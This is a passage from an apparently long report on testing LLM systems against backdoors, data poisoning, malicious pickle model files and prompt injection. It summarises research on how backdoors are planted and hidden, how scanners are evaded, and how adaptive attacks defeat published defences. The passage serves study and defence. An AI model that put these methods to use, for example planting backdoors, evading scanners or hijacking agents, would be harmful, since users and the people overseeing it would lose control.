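They have two main results, which differ in what the tester can examine. The first covers any classifier, but the tester can only submit inputs and read outputs. Like much of modern cryptography, it assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The backdoor responds only to inputs that carry a valid digital signature, which nobody can forge without the key, so nobody without the key can efficiently find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. This remains true for someone who can read the model's code, although that person might notice the signature check.

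In the second result, the tester sees everything, including the weights and the training data. The guarantee is stronger but covers far fewer models, only networks with one hidden layer whose first set of weights is random and never trained. The dishonest trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Anyone who could efficiently distinguish the tampered network from an honest one could also solve a problem that cryptographers believe to be hard. Depending on the type of network, that problem involves either lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) or a hidden cluster in a random graph.

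Neither result shows that an ordinary language model can contain a backdoor that stays hidden from someone with full access to it. Developers normally train all of a network's layers, and Goldwasser and colleagues call their second construction a proof of concept. They leave open whether its backdoor would survive further training. But they proved that a trainer can rewrite any neural network so that standard further training leaves it unchanged. A customer therefore cannot count on a little extra training to remove a backdoor of the first kind. The results also concern only what a malicious trainer could do, not how often anyone does it.

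An outsider who can only poison some of the training data has less power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker whose secret rule for what counts as a trigger reaches the model only through the labels on poisoned examples. If training on those examples teaches the model the rule, a defender with equally many labelled examples could run the same training and recover a working copy of it. A rule too hard for the defender to learn this way is also too hard for the model, so the backdoor never works. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters fitted this pattern.

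Kaneko's proof assumes that the defender already has a representative set of inputs that do and do not trigger the backdoor. In practice, getting those examples may be the hardest part. The proof also concerns reconstructing the trigger rule of a known backdoor, not detecting whether a model has one.

The supplier's honesty therefore matters more to the team behind the email assistant than the model's test scores. Practical scanners may still catch cruder backdoors. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest guarding against the strongest kind by verifying the training process, including the source of its random numbers. They also analyse adding random noise to each input, which can neutralise a backdoor if the defender knows roughly how much the attacker changes the input.

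### Behaviour that training makes rare

Developers train models to avoid harmful behaviour, and tests then measure how rare it has become. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) argue that making a behaviour rare gives little protection against a user who can write a long enough prompt.

Wolf and colleagues treat the model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and a badly behaved part, which starts with a small weight, α. A prompt changes the weights much as evidence changes the odds between two hypotheses, so text that is more typical of the bad part shifts weight towards it. They assume that the two parts remain distinguishable however long the prompt becomes. On average, each further sentence typical of the bad part adds at least β to the log-odds in its favour, which multiplies the odds by about e^β or more.

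Under these assumptions, there is a prompt that brings the model's average behaviour within ε of the bad part's, on a scale from −1 to +1. Its length in sentences is

(log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4) / β.

Because α appears inside a logarithm, making the behaviour much rarer lengthens the required prompt only slightly. If log(1/α) = 20, the bad part starts with a weight of about two in a billion. With β = 10 and ε = 0.1, a prompt of three sentences is still enough. These values of log(1/α) and β are within the ranges that Wolf and colleagues estimated for Llama models.

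The result extends to some common defences. A protective system prompt raises the required attack length in proportion to its own length. Generating n answers and choosing the best-behaved one adds only log n to the sum in brackets. In a conversation, the attacker has to write more to offset the model's own well-behaved replies.

*Fundamental Limitations* describes its result as covering any behaviour that has a finite probability, but the theorem also requires the model to contain a bad part that behaves badly on average after every possible prompt and stays distinguishable from the good part. A model that occasionally produces one bad sentence and then corrects itself may not contain such a part. Whether real models divide up this way is an empirical question, much of which Wolf and colleagues leave to future work.

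Another objection is that a prompt may exist without anyone being able to find it. The proof constructs the prompt by sampling from the bad part, which nobody can extract from a real model. To address this, Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B chat to behave badly and used it as a stand-in for the bad part. Prompts from the copy turned the original's behaviour negative within a few sentences, and a protective system prompt delayed this by about one sentence. That is decent evidence for the mechanism, but the experiments covered only mild behaviours, such as being disagreeable, and a single model family. The score also covers only the next sentence, whereas many harmful tasks need a long and accurate answer.

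The theorem concerns a model with fixed weights and no other protection. It does not cover filters that inspect prompts and answers, or methods that adjust the model's internal state while it runs. Wolf and colleagues note that a limit on prompt length could in theory act as a guardrail. In their experiments, β was about five times larger for the chat model than for the same model before safety training. They conjecture that the training may have made bad behaviour rarer but also easier to bring out with the right prompt, which would matter to anyone who relies on measured rates.

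### Prompt injection and SQL injection

Parameterised queries, the standard fix for SQL injection, work no matter what text a visitor types, so a tester can confirm the fix by reading the code instead of trying every possible input.

David C argued in December 2025 that a language model has no equivalent barrier between instructions and data. If that is right, testers have no such shortcut for prompt injection. Developers can try to detect injections, train models to prioritise the developer's instructions, or mark outside text as data. In David C's view, all three try to impose a distinction that the technology lacks. Marking the data does make attacks harder. Blocking known phrases is a poor defence because an attacker can reword the message endlessly. David C's argument is based on how current models work and is not a mathematical proof.

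David C prefers to compare prompt injection to the old "confused deputy" problem, in which someone with few privileges tricks a more privileged program into acting for them. Developers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but a language model is "inherently confusable", so they should assume that an attacker may gain direct use of every tool the model can call. David C advises that a task may not suit a language model if the organisation cannot accept the risk that remains after other precautions.

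The software around the model may still provide the guarantee that the model cannot. Suppose the email assistant's send function accepts only addresses on a user-approved list that the model cannot edit. Testers can then check a short piece of ordinary code and conclude that this function will not send mail to an unapproved address, even if every injection succeeds. David C recommends such non-AI safeguards over attempts to keep malicious text away from the model, and points to *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* for designs suited to different uses.

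This reply is convincing, but it covers only the actions that the safeguard controls. A planted message could still falsify a summary, and an attacker who has taken over an approved contact's account could still receive mail. The safeguard also makes the assistant less useful, because it can no longer answer a new correspondent without the user's help. Monitoring can reduce the remaining risk, because attackers usually need several attempts to refine an attack, and the failed tool calls may expose the attempts.

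### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

A product may receive billions of queries, far more than anyone can test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict the worst result in a large deployment from a much smaller sample. Their method uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare extremes, and has four steps:

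1. For each test query, estimate the chance p that a response shows the unwanted behaviour. This is often above zero even for a query that looks safe on a single try.
2. Convert each p into a score, −log(−log p), and keep the ten highest.
3. Fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher. The theory predicts a roughly straight line at the extreme end.
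4. Extend the line to the planned number of queries and read off the expected worst case.

When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse fell within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% did, and 34% were too low, which is the dangerous direction. The forecasts are useful for spotting a problem early, but a factor of ten either way is too wide for decisions that need precision. Most of the experiments also measured the probability of one specified harmful output, which takes little compute but misses other wordings of the same information.

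Later work estimates the probability of rare failures more directly. Angell and colleagues make an unsafe version of a model by altering its internal activations, sample from that version, and reweight the results to match the original. With 500 samples, they could estimate a harm probability of around one in 10,000 for a given query. By the 3/n rule, ordinary testing would need 30,000 tries without a harmful response to rule out a rate that high. The method requires access to the model's weights, so the supplier of a closed model could use it but most customers could not. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) instead fine-tunes a model so that forecasts of its rare failures become more accurate.

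In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate how rare severe model behaviour is, using only prompts and responses. They search in stages for increasingly severe behaviour, track how rare each stage is, and can get an estimate from as few as 200 evaluations. They measured excessively long and repetitive output, not security failures. Their probabilities apply only to an artificial set of prompts, and they warn against reading them as rates for real use.

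Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test so far in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took past ChatGPT conversations and had a new OpenAI model write the next reply. Most predicted rates of misbehaviour were within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low, mainly because the simulated environment did not match the real one. Overall, the forecasts for that model were no better than assuming its predecessor's rates would continue, though they were better for most behaviours whose rates changed substantially.

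Williams and colleagues sampled about 700,000 items and put their threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour at roughly 0.003%. This is about seven times the threshold that the 3/n rule would give, because they assume that an audit needs ten examples to notice a new behaviour and allow for up to ten new behaviours at once. Even this sample is small compared with the scale of use. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of 1 million.

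These forecasts depend on future queries resembling the sampled ones. Jones and colleagues studied only attackers who do not adapt, and they acknowledge that real attackers may adjust their queries to the model. For the email assistant, the methods could help predict how often ordinary mail will confuse it, but not what a determined attacker will achieve.

### What a clean report can claim

One verified success is enough to prove that a weakness exists, but no number of failed attempts can prove that there is none. The team testing the email assistant could reasonably report that it sent 300 independent messages from a described set to a named version with its normal permissions, and that the judge detected no disclosure. The team would also report that a success rate of up to 1% on such messages remains possible. These results would fall well short of showing that the assistant is resistant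 to prompt injection.

Some assurances have to come from evidence other than testing. A claim that the model has no backdoor depends on who trained it and how, and a claim that outsiders cannot receive private mail should be based on the code that controls sending. If the testers also ran an adaptive search, the report should describe their skills, time and access, because readers cannot otherwise judge how much evidence a failed search provides.

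These limits apply to people as much as to automated tools. A tool can make the 6,000 tries that a person has no time for, so in theory automation is better suited to measuring a rate on a known set of inputs. Finding inputs outside that set depends on the quality of the search, and there is no theoretical answer to whether people or tools search better.

Readers of a clean report also have to consider how widely the product will be used. If an attacker sends one message to each of the 10,000 mailboxes the assistant serves, a success rate of 1% would expose about 100 of them. That might be tolerable if the assistant could only draft replies for approval, but not if it could send them itself.

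## Experiments on training data and model files

Researchers have planted flaws themselves to measure how easily an outsider could plant a backdoor and how often practical scanners would catch it. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor, but their proof does not cover either question.

### Who can alter public training data

Most early research on data poisoning assumed that the attacker could already change the training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an outsider could do so.

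Attackers can replace images in some large training collections. For reasons of cost, privacy and copyright, publishers often distribute these collections as lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. Whoever owns an address can change its image at any time, and some of the domain names on the lists had expired, so anyone could buy them. In 2023, $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, each of which lists hundreds of millions of images. COYO-700M was vulnerable from the day of its release because collecting the addresses had taken nearly a year and some domains had already expired.

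Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets and logged the requests to them, without serving any altered images. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. To test the effect of such poisoning, they replaced 1,000 images (0.00025% of the total) in a private copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. The attack made the model mislabel a chosen image in 60% of attempts.

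The other attack targets Wikipedia, a common source of training text. Volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes, but developers train on periodic snapshots, which preserve whatever an article contained at that moment. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could use the predictable snapshot schedule to get edits into 6.5% of English articles. They made no edits to test this, and the estimate ignores account bans and limits on rapid editing, so the achievable share is probably lower. They also checked two of the image datasets for signs of the expired-domain attack and found none.

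Six of the image datasets now publish a cryptographic hash of each image, a short value that changes if the file changes at all. Carlini and colleagues also added a hash check to the most popular download tool. Discarding every image that fails the check stops the expired-domain attack completely, but it also discards many harmless images, because resizing an image or saving it in another format changes its hash. Of the 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the original hash.

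A hash is also useless if nobody checks it. Two older datasets of faces had hashes, but only one of the six most popular download scripts for each could verify them. Three large datasets released after the paper first appeared have no hashes. For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues recommended taking articles in random order, or holding back each snapshot long enough for trusted editors to undo vandalism. Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the weakness.

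None of this protects a general crawl of the web, which has no trusted original to compare with. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, point to public comment sections, where outsiders can add text to pages they do not own. They also introduce a method for estimating how much planted text survives crawling and filtering. Developers discard much of what they collect, but most poisoning experiments put the poison straight into the training set, according to *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (2026). An attacker's real success rate could therefore be well below the experimental figures. However, the same paper warns that harmless-looking samples can weaken a model's safety training and still pass a content filter, so a developer cannot assume that filtering has removed the problem.

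### How much poison a model needs

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of documents needed to poison a model stays roughly constant as the training set grows, rather than rising in proportion. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in each model's training data. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

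The planted behaviour was harmless: producing gibberish when a trigger phrase appeared. This is easy to measure because gibberish is much less predictable than ordinary text. The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, even though 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text of the 13-billion-parameter models.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters to comply with harmful requests if a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the attack succeeded, even when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) reports a threshold of about 50 poisoned examples in fine-tuning sets of 1,000 to 10,000.

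The figure of 250 documents applies to a backdoor that makes a model output gibberish, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether more complex behaviours need more documents. They also did not give their pretrained models the instruction and safety training that developers normally apply. In a smaller experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

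In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which came from poisoned documents. They then turned each model into a command-line agent by training it on clean data in three stages: example answers, human preferences, and practice tasks with checkable results. The planted behaviour was to download and run a program of the attacker's choice.

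The backdoor survived all three stages. One version had an ordinary trigger, a file path containing a particular company's name. On 92.7% of test prompts with such a path, the largest agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries, and on a single try it did so about 51% of the time. Another version, triggered by a rare string of characters hidden in outside text, worked at least once in 32 tries on only 10.5% of prompts. Without the trigger, the finished agents issued the command in at most 0.06% of tries. They also did about as well as unpoisoned agents on tests of ability, so a tester who did not know the trigger would have had almost no reason to suspect a backdoor.

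However, this attack needed far more poisoned documents than the gibberish one. In a corpus of that size, 0.1% is about 500,000 documents. Hu and colleagues also trained five models with 250 poisoned documents each, and none of the finished agents issued the command. With 2,500, agents issued it for at most 1.4% of prompts in 32 tries.

These low-dose results are only suggestive, because each comes from a single training run and results vary widely between runs. At the full dose, three runs of the 1.7-billion-parameter agent with the ordinary trigger gave success rates from 24% to 84%. With 50,000 documents and the rare trigger, an agent of that size reached 20.8% while the larger one reached 0.8%, although the larger one had also been trained on more clean text. A roughly constant number of documents may still be enough for each kind of behaviour, but the number is probably much higher for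 complex behaviours than for gibberish.

It is also unclear how the results apply to the largest commercial models. At the full dose, success rose with model size, and Hu and colleagues expect bigger models to be at least as vulnerable, but they could not afford to train any. The email assistant's supplier can most safely assume that a few hundred hostile pages could plant a backdoor that causes a nuisance, but that one that takes harmful actions would probably require many more.

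Hu and colleagues suggest controlling the sources of training data but consider monitoring the agent's actions more practical. Whatever the trigger, the agent must still issue a command, and ordinary software can block that command or hold it for a person's approval. A send function that accepts only approved addresses would stop the email assistant from sending messages elsewhere, whether a planted message or a backdoor caused the attempt.

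### Model files that run code

An attacker who can alter a model file doesn't need to poison any training data. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes malicious code that runs when someone loads the file from hidden behaviour in the weights. Malicious code is an ordinary malware problem, although the way people share models makes it worse.

Many model files use pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved object, and these instructions can call almost any Python function. Loading a hostile file can therefore steal passwords or give an attacker remote access before anyone has asked the model a question. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PickleBall*, describe three responses:

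- Safer formats such as SafeTensors store the weights without any instructions to run.
- Restricted loaders read pickle files but allow only functions on an approved list.
- Scanners inspect a file, or watch it load, and raise an alarm if it uses functions or operations on a list of dangerous ones.

Safer formats have not replaced pickle. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues examined 16,661 popular repositories on Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing models. About 45% contained a pickle file, and 21% offered their models only in that format. Publishers who convert a model to SafeTensors often leave the old pickle file beside it. Kellas and colleagues also cite a study that found the rate of malicious models uploaded to the platform rose fivefold in a year.

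They then compared four tools on 252 harmless model files and 84 malicious ones, some real and some made for testing. One was their own PickleBall, a restricted loader. It analyses the source code of the library that produced a model to work out which functions a legitimate file would need.

| Tool | How it works | Malicious files missed | Harmless files flagged or blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Scanner that inspects the file | 10.7% | 6.3% |
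| ModelTracer | Scanner that watches the file load | 47.6% | 0% |
| PyTorch's weights-only loader | One approved list for all models | 0% | 37.7% |
| PickleBall | A separate approved list for each library | 0% | 20.2% |

The scanners missed files because no list of dangerous functions is complete. Five of ModelScan's nine misses used functions that were not on its list, and three more brought in harmful content only during loading. ModelTracer monitored a few system operations and did not check for suspicious file reads and writes. A longer list would catch more, but an attacker can test a file against a public scanner before uploading it.

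Restricted loaders avoid this problem by refusing anything unfamiliar. They missed none of the 84 malicious files tested, but by the 3/n rule their miss rate on similar files could still be about 3.5%. Kellas and colleagues also acknowledge that an attacker might combine permitted functions into something harmful, although they know of no such attack.

The rate of false alarms depends heavily on which files a team uses. All 95 harmless files that PyTorch's loader blocked came from four libraries, and 51 came from one image-recognition library. A team that uses none of the four might see no false alarms. In a separate sample of 1,426 popular repositories with only pickle files, the loader would have blocked at least one file in 15.4% of them.

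Even a low false-alarm rate creates a lot of work for a platform that scans every upload. Suppose one file in 1,000 is malicious. At ModelScan's measured rates, a scan of 100,000 files would catch 89 of the 100 malicious ones and flag about 6,300 harmless ones, so only about one alarm in 70 would be real. When Hugging Face's own scanner flagged a popular language-analysis model, Kellas and colleagues had to read both the file's operations and the library's source code to confirm that it was harmless. Few users would go to that trouble, and people who see many false alarms tend to ignore the real ones.

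### Scanning the weights for backdoors

A safe file format does not protect against a backdoor, because the backdoor is in the weights. Microsoft released research on a backdoor scanner in February 2026. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes the scanner, which is designed for a user who has the model's files but does not know the trigger or the hidden behaviour.

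The scanner relies on two observations. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor, so they can be made to repeat them. A trigger also changes how the model works internally. The model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt, and the output becomes more predictable. The scan has four steps:

1. Get the model to reproduce fragments of its training data.
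2. Find strings of text that recur in those fragments.
3. Score each string by how strongly it produces the internal signs of a trigger, and keep the ten best.
4. Add each of the ten to ordinary prompts and check whether the model's behaviour changes sharply.

The scanner does not have to recover the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to set off the behaviour.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, 45 of which they made themselves. It detected 36 of the 41 models that responded to the trigger with a fixed phrase, and five of the six that responded by writing insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that sample is too small to rule out a false-alarm rate of up to about 21%.

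On backdoored versions of Llama-3.1-8B, the new scanner's developers report a detection rate of 83%, compared with 77% for an earlier scanner called BAIT and 42% for another called ICLScan. ICLScan did worst even though they had specified which hidden behaviour to test for. They ran this comparison themselves, on models they had built, so an independent test would be more convincing.

All the tested backdoors had fixed triggers and entered the models through fine-tuning. The results therefore don't show whether the scanner would find a backdoor from poisoned pretraining data, such as the one Hu and colleagues planted. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not study triggers that vary or depend on context, and they note that an attacker could train a model to ignore inexact versions of its trigger. Microsoft says the method works best when the hidden behaviour is a fixed response, and may miss triggers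 that publishers insert to identify copies of a model. The scanner also cannot examine closed models, which users can only query. Microsoft recommends using it as one part of a broader defence.

Later experiments suggest that triggers based on meaning are a real gap. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) used a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive talk about a fictional series. Only one of 512 sampled outputs related to the backdoor, which would leave a scanner little to search. The experiment tested only the scanner's premise, on one model and with plain random sampling, so it does not give a miss rate for the full method. When Qin, Hua and colleagues already knew the hidden behaviour, they could work out meaning-based triggers for toy backdoors but not in more realistic settings.

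Attackers can also adapt to the scanner. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, found part of the trigger by analysing the model's weights, without running the model. The method worked on all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, but on none of 16 when the attacker trained the model to evade it. The attacker could do this without weakening the backdoor. A detection rate measured on attackers who do not know about a scanner may therefore be a poor estimate of the rate for those who do.

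Combining methods could make evasion harder. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) presents a scanner that analyses differences in the weights, searches for triggers, and examines the model's internal activity and output. Another option is to monitor the model while it runs. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites controlled experiments in which simple classifiers used a model's internal activity to distinguish imminent misbehaviour from normal operation almost perfectly. Such a monitor reacts only after the trigger arrives, so it could protect a live email assistant but would not help a team decide whether to install the model.

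The scanners' misses support the claim that automated tools overlook weaknesses, but they do not show that people would do better. Someone typing questions into a backdoored model has very little chance of finding an unknown trigger, and nobody can inspect billions of weights by hand. In this part of the pipeline, human judgement is more useful for deciding which suppliers to trust and for investigating what a tool has flagged.

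### What a pipeline assessment has to check

A backdoored model can answer every test question normally. A malicious file can do damage while it loads and still produce a working model, and a document store can change after a test. Assessors therefore need records and access beyond the finished model's answers.

| Part of the pipeline | What to establish | Useful evidence | What remains uncertain |
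|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Who could add or change material, and when | List of sources, collection dates, hashes, filtering records | Whether an approved source contained poison |
| Model files | Whether the file is the one its publisher released | Hash or digital signature obtained separately from the file | Whether the publisher was honest or careful |
| Dependencies | What code loads the model, and what else it loads | List of software versions, loading code, a trial run in isolation | Flaws that nobody has yet found in the approved code |
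| Retrieval stores | Which people and programs can add or change documents | Permission settings, attempts to write from test accounts, change logs | Whether someone with permission will misuse it |

Fine-tuning data deserves more scrutiny than its size suggests, because a few dozen to a few hundred poisoned examples were enough for an attack to work in the experiments. Souly and colleagues note that developers often obtain this data from outside contractors. The set is small enough for an assessor to trace each batch to the person or company that supplied it, which is impossible for a crawl of the public web. A customer that buys a finished model cannot trace the data itself, so it has to ask the supplier for the records and treat a refusal as a risk.

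A matching hash shows that nobody has altered a model file since the publisher calculated the hash, but it doesn't rule out a backdoor that was already there. The assessor also has to check the file that the product loads. If the team has fine-tuned or compressed the model since downloading it, the publisher's hash no longer applies, and the team needs a record of each change and a new hash for the result.

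Dependencies can disable a precaution without the team noticing. PyTorch's restricted loader has been on by default since late 2024, but Kellas and colleagues found that flair, a popular language library, switches it off so that its own models will load. They also found two speech models that passed the initial check and then loaded another pickle file during use. Even large language models released in SafeTensors can acquire a pickle file when someone fine-tunes them and packages the training settings with them. An assessor who checks only the format of the main file would miss all of these problems.

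An attacker can poison a retrieval store, the collection of documents that a system searches before answering, without touching the model. A large store gives little protection, because the search picks out the few documents that match a question. The review *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an attack called PoisonedRAG that succeeded more than 90% of the time with five planted documents per targeted question. The attack in *CamoDocs* (2026) used ten planted documents per question, which together made up about 0.019% of a store of 5.2 million.

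*CamoDocs* also tested TrustRAG, a filter that looks for suspicious clusters of similar documents. When the attacker planted 25 documents per question, the filter removed about half of them and the attack succeeded only 19% of the time. The paper suggests that the large number of similar documents made the cluster easier to spot. Such a filter is therefore likely to be weakest against a small, careful attack, and limiting who can write to the document store is a more dependable control.

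For the email assistant, that control is only partly available. A company can restrict who edits its shared documents, and an assessor can test this by trying to add a file from an account without permission. But the assistant also retrieves passages from the mailbox, and no permission setting prevents strangers from adding to it. The assessor should therefore also check whether the software records the source of each retrieved passage.

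## Experiments on models and agents: fixed attacks against adaptive ones

Attackers can adapt to defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, as they can to backdoor scanners. Developers usually test these defences with a fixed set of known attacks, but a real attacker can notice that one attack has failed and try another.

Experiments comparing fixed and adaptive attacks keep the target constant, including the model, its tools, its tasks and any defence, and change only the attacker. Researchers run the fixed attacks, then the adaptive ones, and compare the success rates. If the same judge scores both, any difference must come from the attacker. However, adaptive attackers usually also get more tries and more effort, so the comparison rarely isolates the effect of adapting.

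### AgentDojo, a simulated workplace

Many of these studies use AgentDojo, a test environment from researchers at ETH Zurich. It simulates a bank, a travel booking service, a workplace chat, and an office with email, calendar and files. In each scenario, a user gives the agent an ordinary task, and the agent comes across planted text containing instructions to do something else. AgentDojo has more than 900 pairings of user tasks and malicious tasks (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026, *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*).

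The judge is ordinary code that inspects the simulated world afterwards, for example to see whether an email went out or money moved. This is more reliable than using a language model as the judge. When Hofer and colleagues used one to guide their attacks on a small open model, only about half of the attacks that the judge marked as successful had worked.

AgentDojo's built-in attacks are static, so they are a convenient baseline for comparison with adaptive ones.

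### Attacks written for one model

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published an early comparison of fixed and adaptive attacks in January 2025. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests on Anthropic's October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was one of the best models at resisting AgentDojo's built-in attacks.

Red teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks for this model using a random subset of the user tasks in the office setting, then tested them on office tasks they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing attack. Its success on held-back tasks shows that it was not simply fitted to particular requests. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, so an attacker may not need detailed knowledge of the product.

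CAISI also examined how much repetition helps an attacker. It used five malicious tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt at each task to 80% with 25.

If every attempt had had the same independent 57% chance of success, 25 failures in a row would have had a probability of less than one in a billion, and the average success rate within 25 attempts would have been practically 100%. Even a 6% chance per attempt gives about an 80% chance of at least one success in 25. Since the average was only 80%, some cases must have had a chance below about 6% per attempt, while others succeeded most of the time.

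CAISI's breakdown by task fits this explanation. Planted instructions often made the agent run a malicious program, but they had a low success rate for file theft. An overall average hides such differences, so a team testing the email assistant should report a separate success rate for each harm.

Results for a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, vary just as much with the setting. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that an attack failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, the attack succeeded at least once in 78.6% of cases without extra safeguards and 57.1% with them. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one success would have been almost certain long before the 200th attempt, so some of these cases must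 also have been much harder than others.

### Twelve published defences

In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations applied the same design to defences. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences of four kinds:

- Prompting defences add instructions or markers that help the model keep to the user's request.
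- Training defences fine-tune the model on examples of attacks.
- Filters use a separate model to detect and block suspicious text.
- Secret-knowledge defences run a hidden check that the attacker is assumed not to know about.

The attackers also came from four families: gradient-based methods, reinforcement learning, search and human red teaming. For each defence, Nasr and colleagues chose the attackers they thought most likely to succeed. The attack success rates originally reported for most of the defences were near zero, but the adaptive attackers beat most of the defences more than 90% of the time. For MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, the reported success rate of AgentDojo's static attacks was 2%. The search attack raised this to 96%.

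The table shows success rates on AgentDojo for five of the defences and for no defence, with two underlying models.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search attack | GPT-5 Mini, static attack | GPT-5 Mini, search attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (marks which text to trust) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
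| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON (hidden second run) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The static attack never succeeded on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so a developer could have added a useless filter and reported perfect protection. The search attack succeeded 75% of the time, both with no defence and with PromptGuard. Any test of a defence therefore needs an attack that often succeeds against the undefended model.

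The same results show that a defence can fail often and still help. Spotlighting and PIGuard each prevented about a third of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded on GPT-5 Mini. But with PIGuard, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only 39% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, compared with 74% without it.

Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. In every scenario, at least one participant succeeded, while the static attack succeeded in none. So each defence had a weakness, though not necessarily one that was easy to find. In one MELON challenge, for example, 11.1% of submissions beat a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro without the defence, compared with 0.4% with it.

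An automated attacker can also exploit the judge instead of the target. In one experiment, the attacker learned to score highly through a known quirk of language models, so its score did not measure the strength of the defence. Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand to exclude such cases.

### Access, budgets and automation

The conditions favoured these attackers. They could see how the target responded and, when attacking a filter, its confidence score. Someone who emails a stranger's assistant normally sees neither. The search attack could make up to 800 queries per scenario, and Nasr and colleagues set no tight limit on computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much computing power that would take.

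The number of queries an attack needs still matters to a company deciding which risks to accept, but the successful attacks needed fewer than the limit suggests. Across the combinations of model and defence, the median number of queries before the first success ranged from 13 to 110. These medians leave out scenarios in which the attack never succeeded, so they understate the effort an attacker should expect.

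More access to a model does not always help an attacker. Hofer and colleagues compared an attack that used a small model's internal weights with one that could only send queries and read the replies. The attack using the weights succeeded about 24% of the time, and the query-only attack about 45%. An attacker can also practise on a copy of the target. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which OpenAI's automated attacker rehearsed on a simulation of an AI-run vending machine business in the company's office. It then achieved all three of its goals on the real system, including cancelling another customer's order. An attacker targeting the email assistant could probably rehearse by opening their own account.

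Another limitation is that Nasr and colleagues evaluated each defence in isolation. They say that combining several filters did not stop their attacks, but a product can also have other protections, such as narrow permissions, monitoring and human approval. An attack that gets past a filter 90% of the time may therefore cause harm less often in a product that uses that filter.

Nasr and colleagues left out CaMeL and similar designs, in which the agent plans its actions before it reads any outside text, so their study doesn't show that every known kind of defence fails. They explain that attacks on these designs were guaranteed to fail in most of the selected scenarios, and that the designs suit only a limited set of tasks.

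The study's results are much stronger evidence against fixed tests than against automation. Software carried out many of the successful attacks, including the search attack in the table. The static attack was also automated, and it differed from the search attack mainly in that it could not adapt when an attempt failed.

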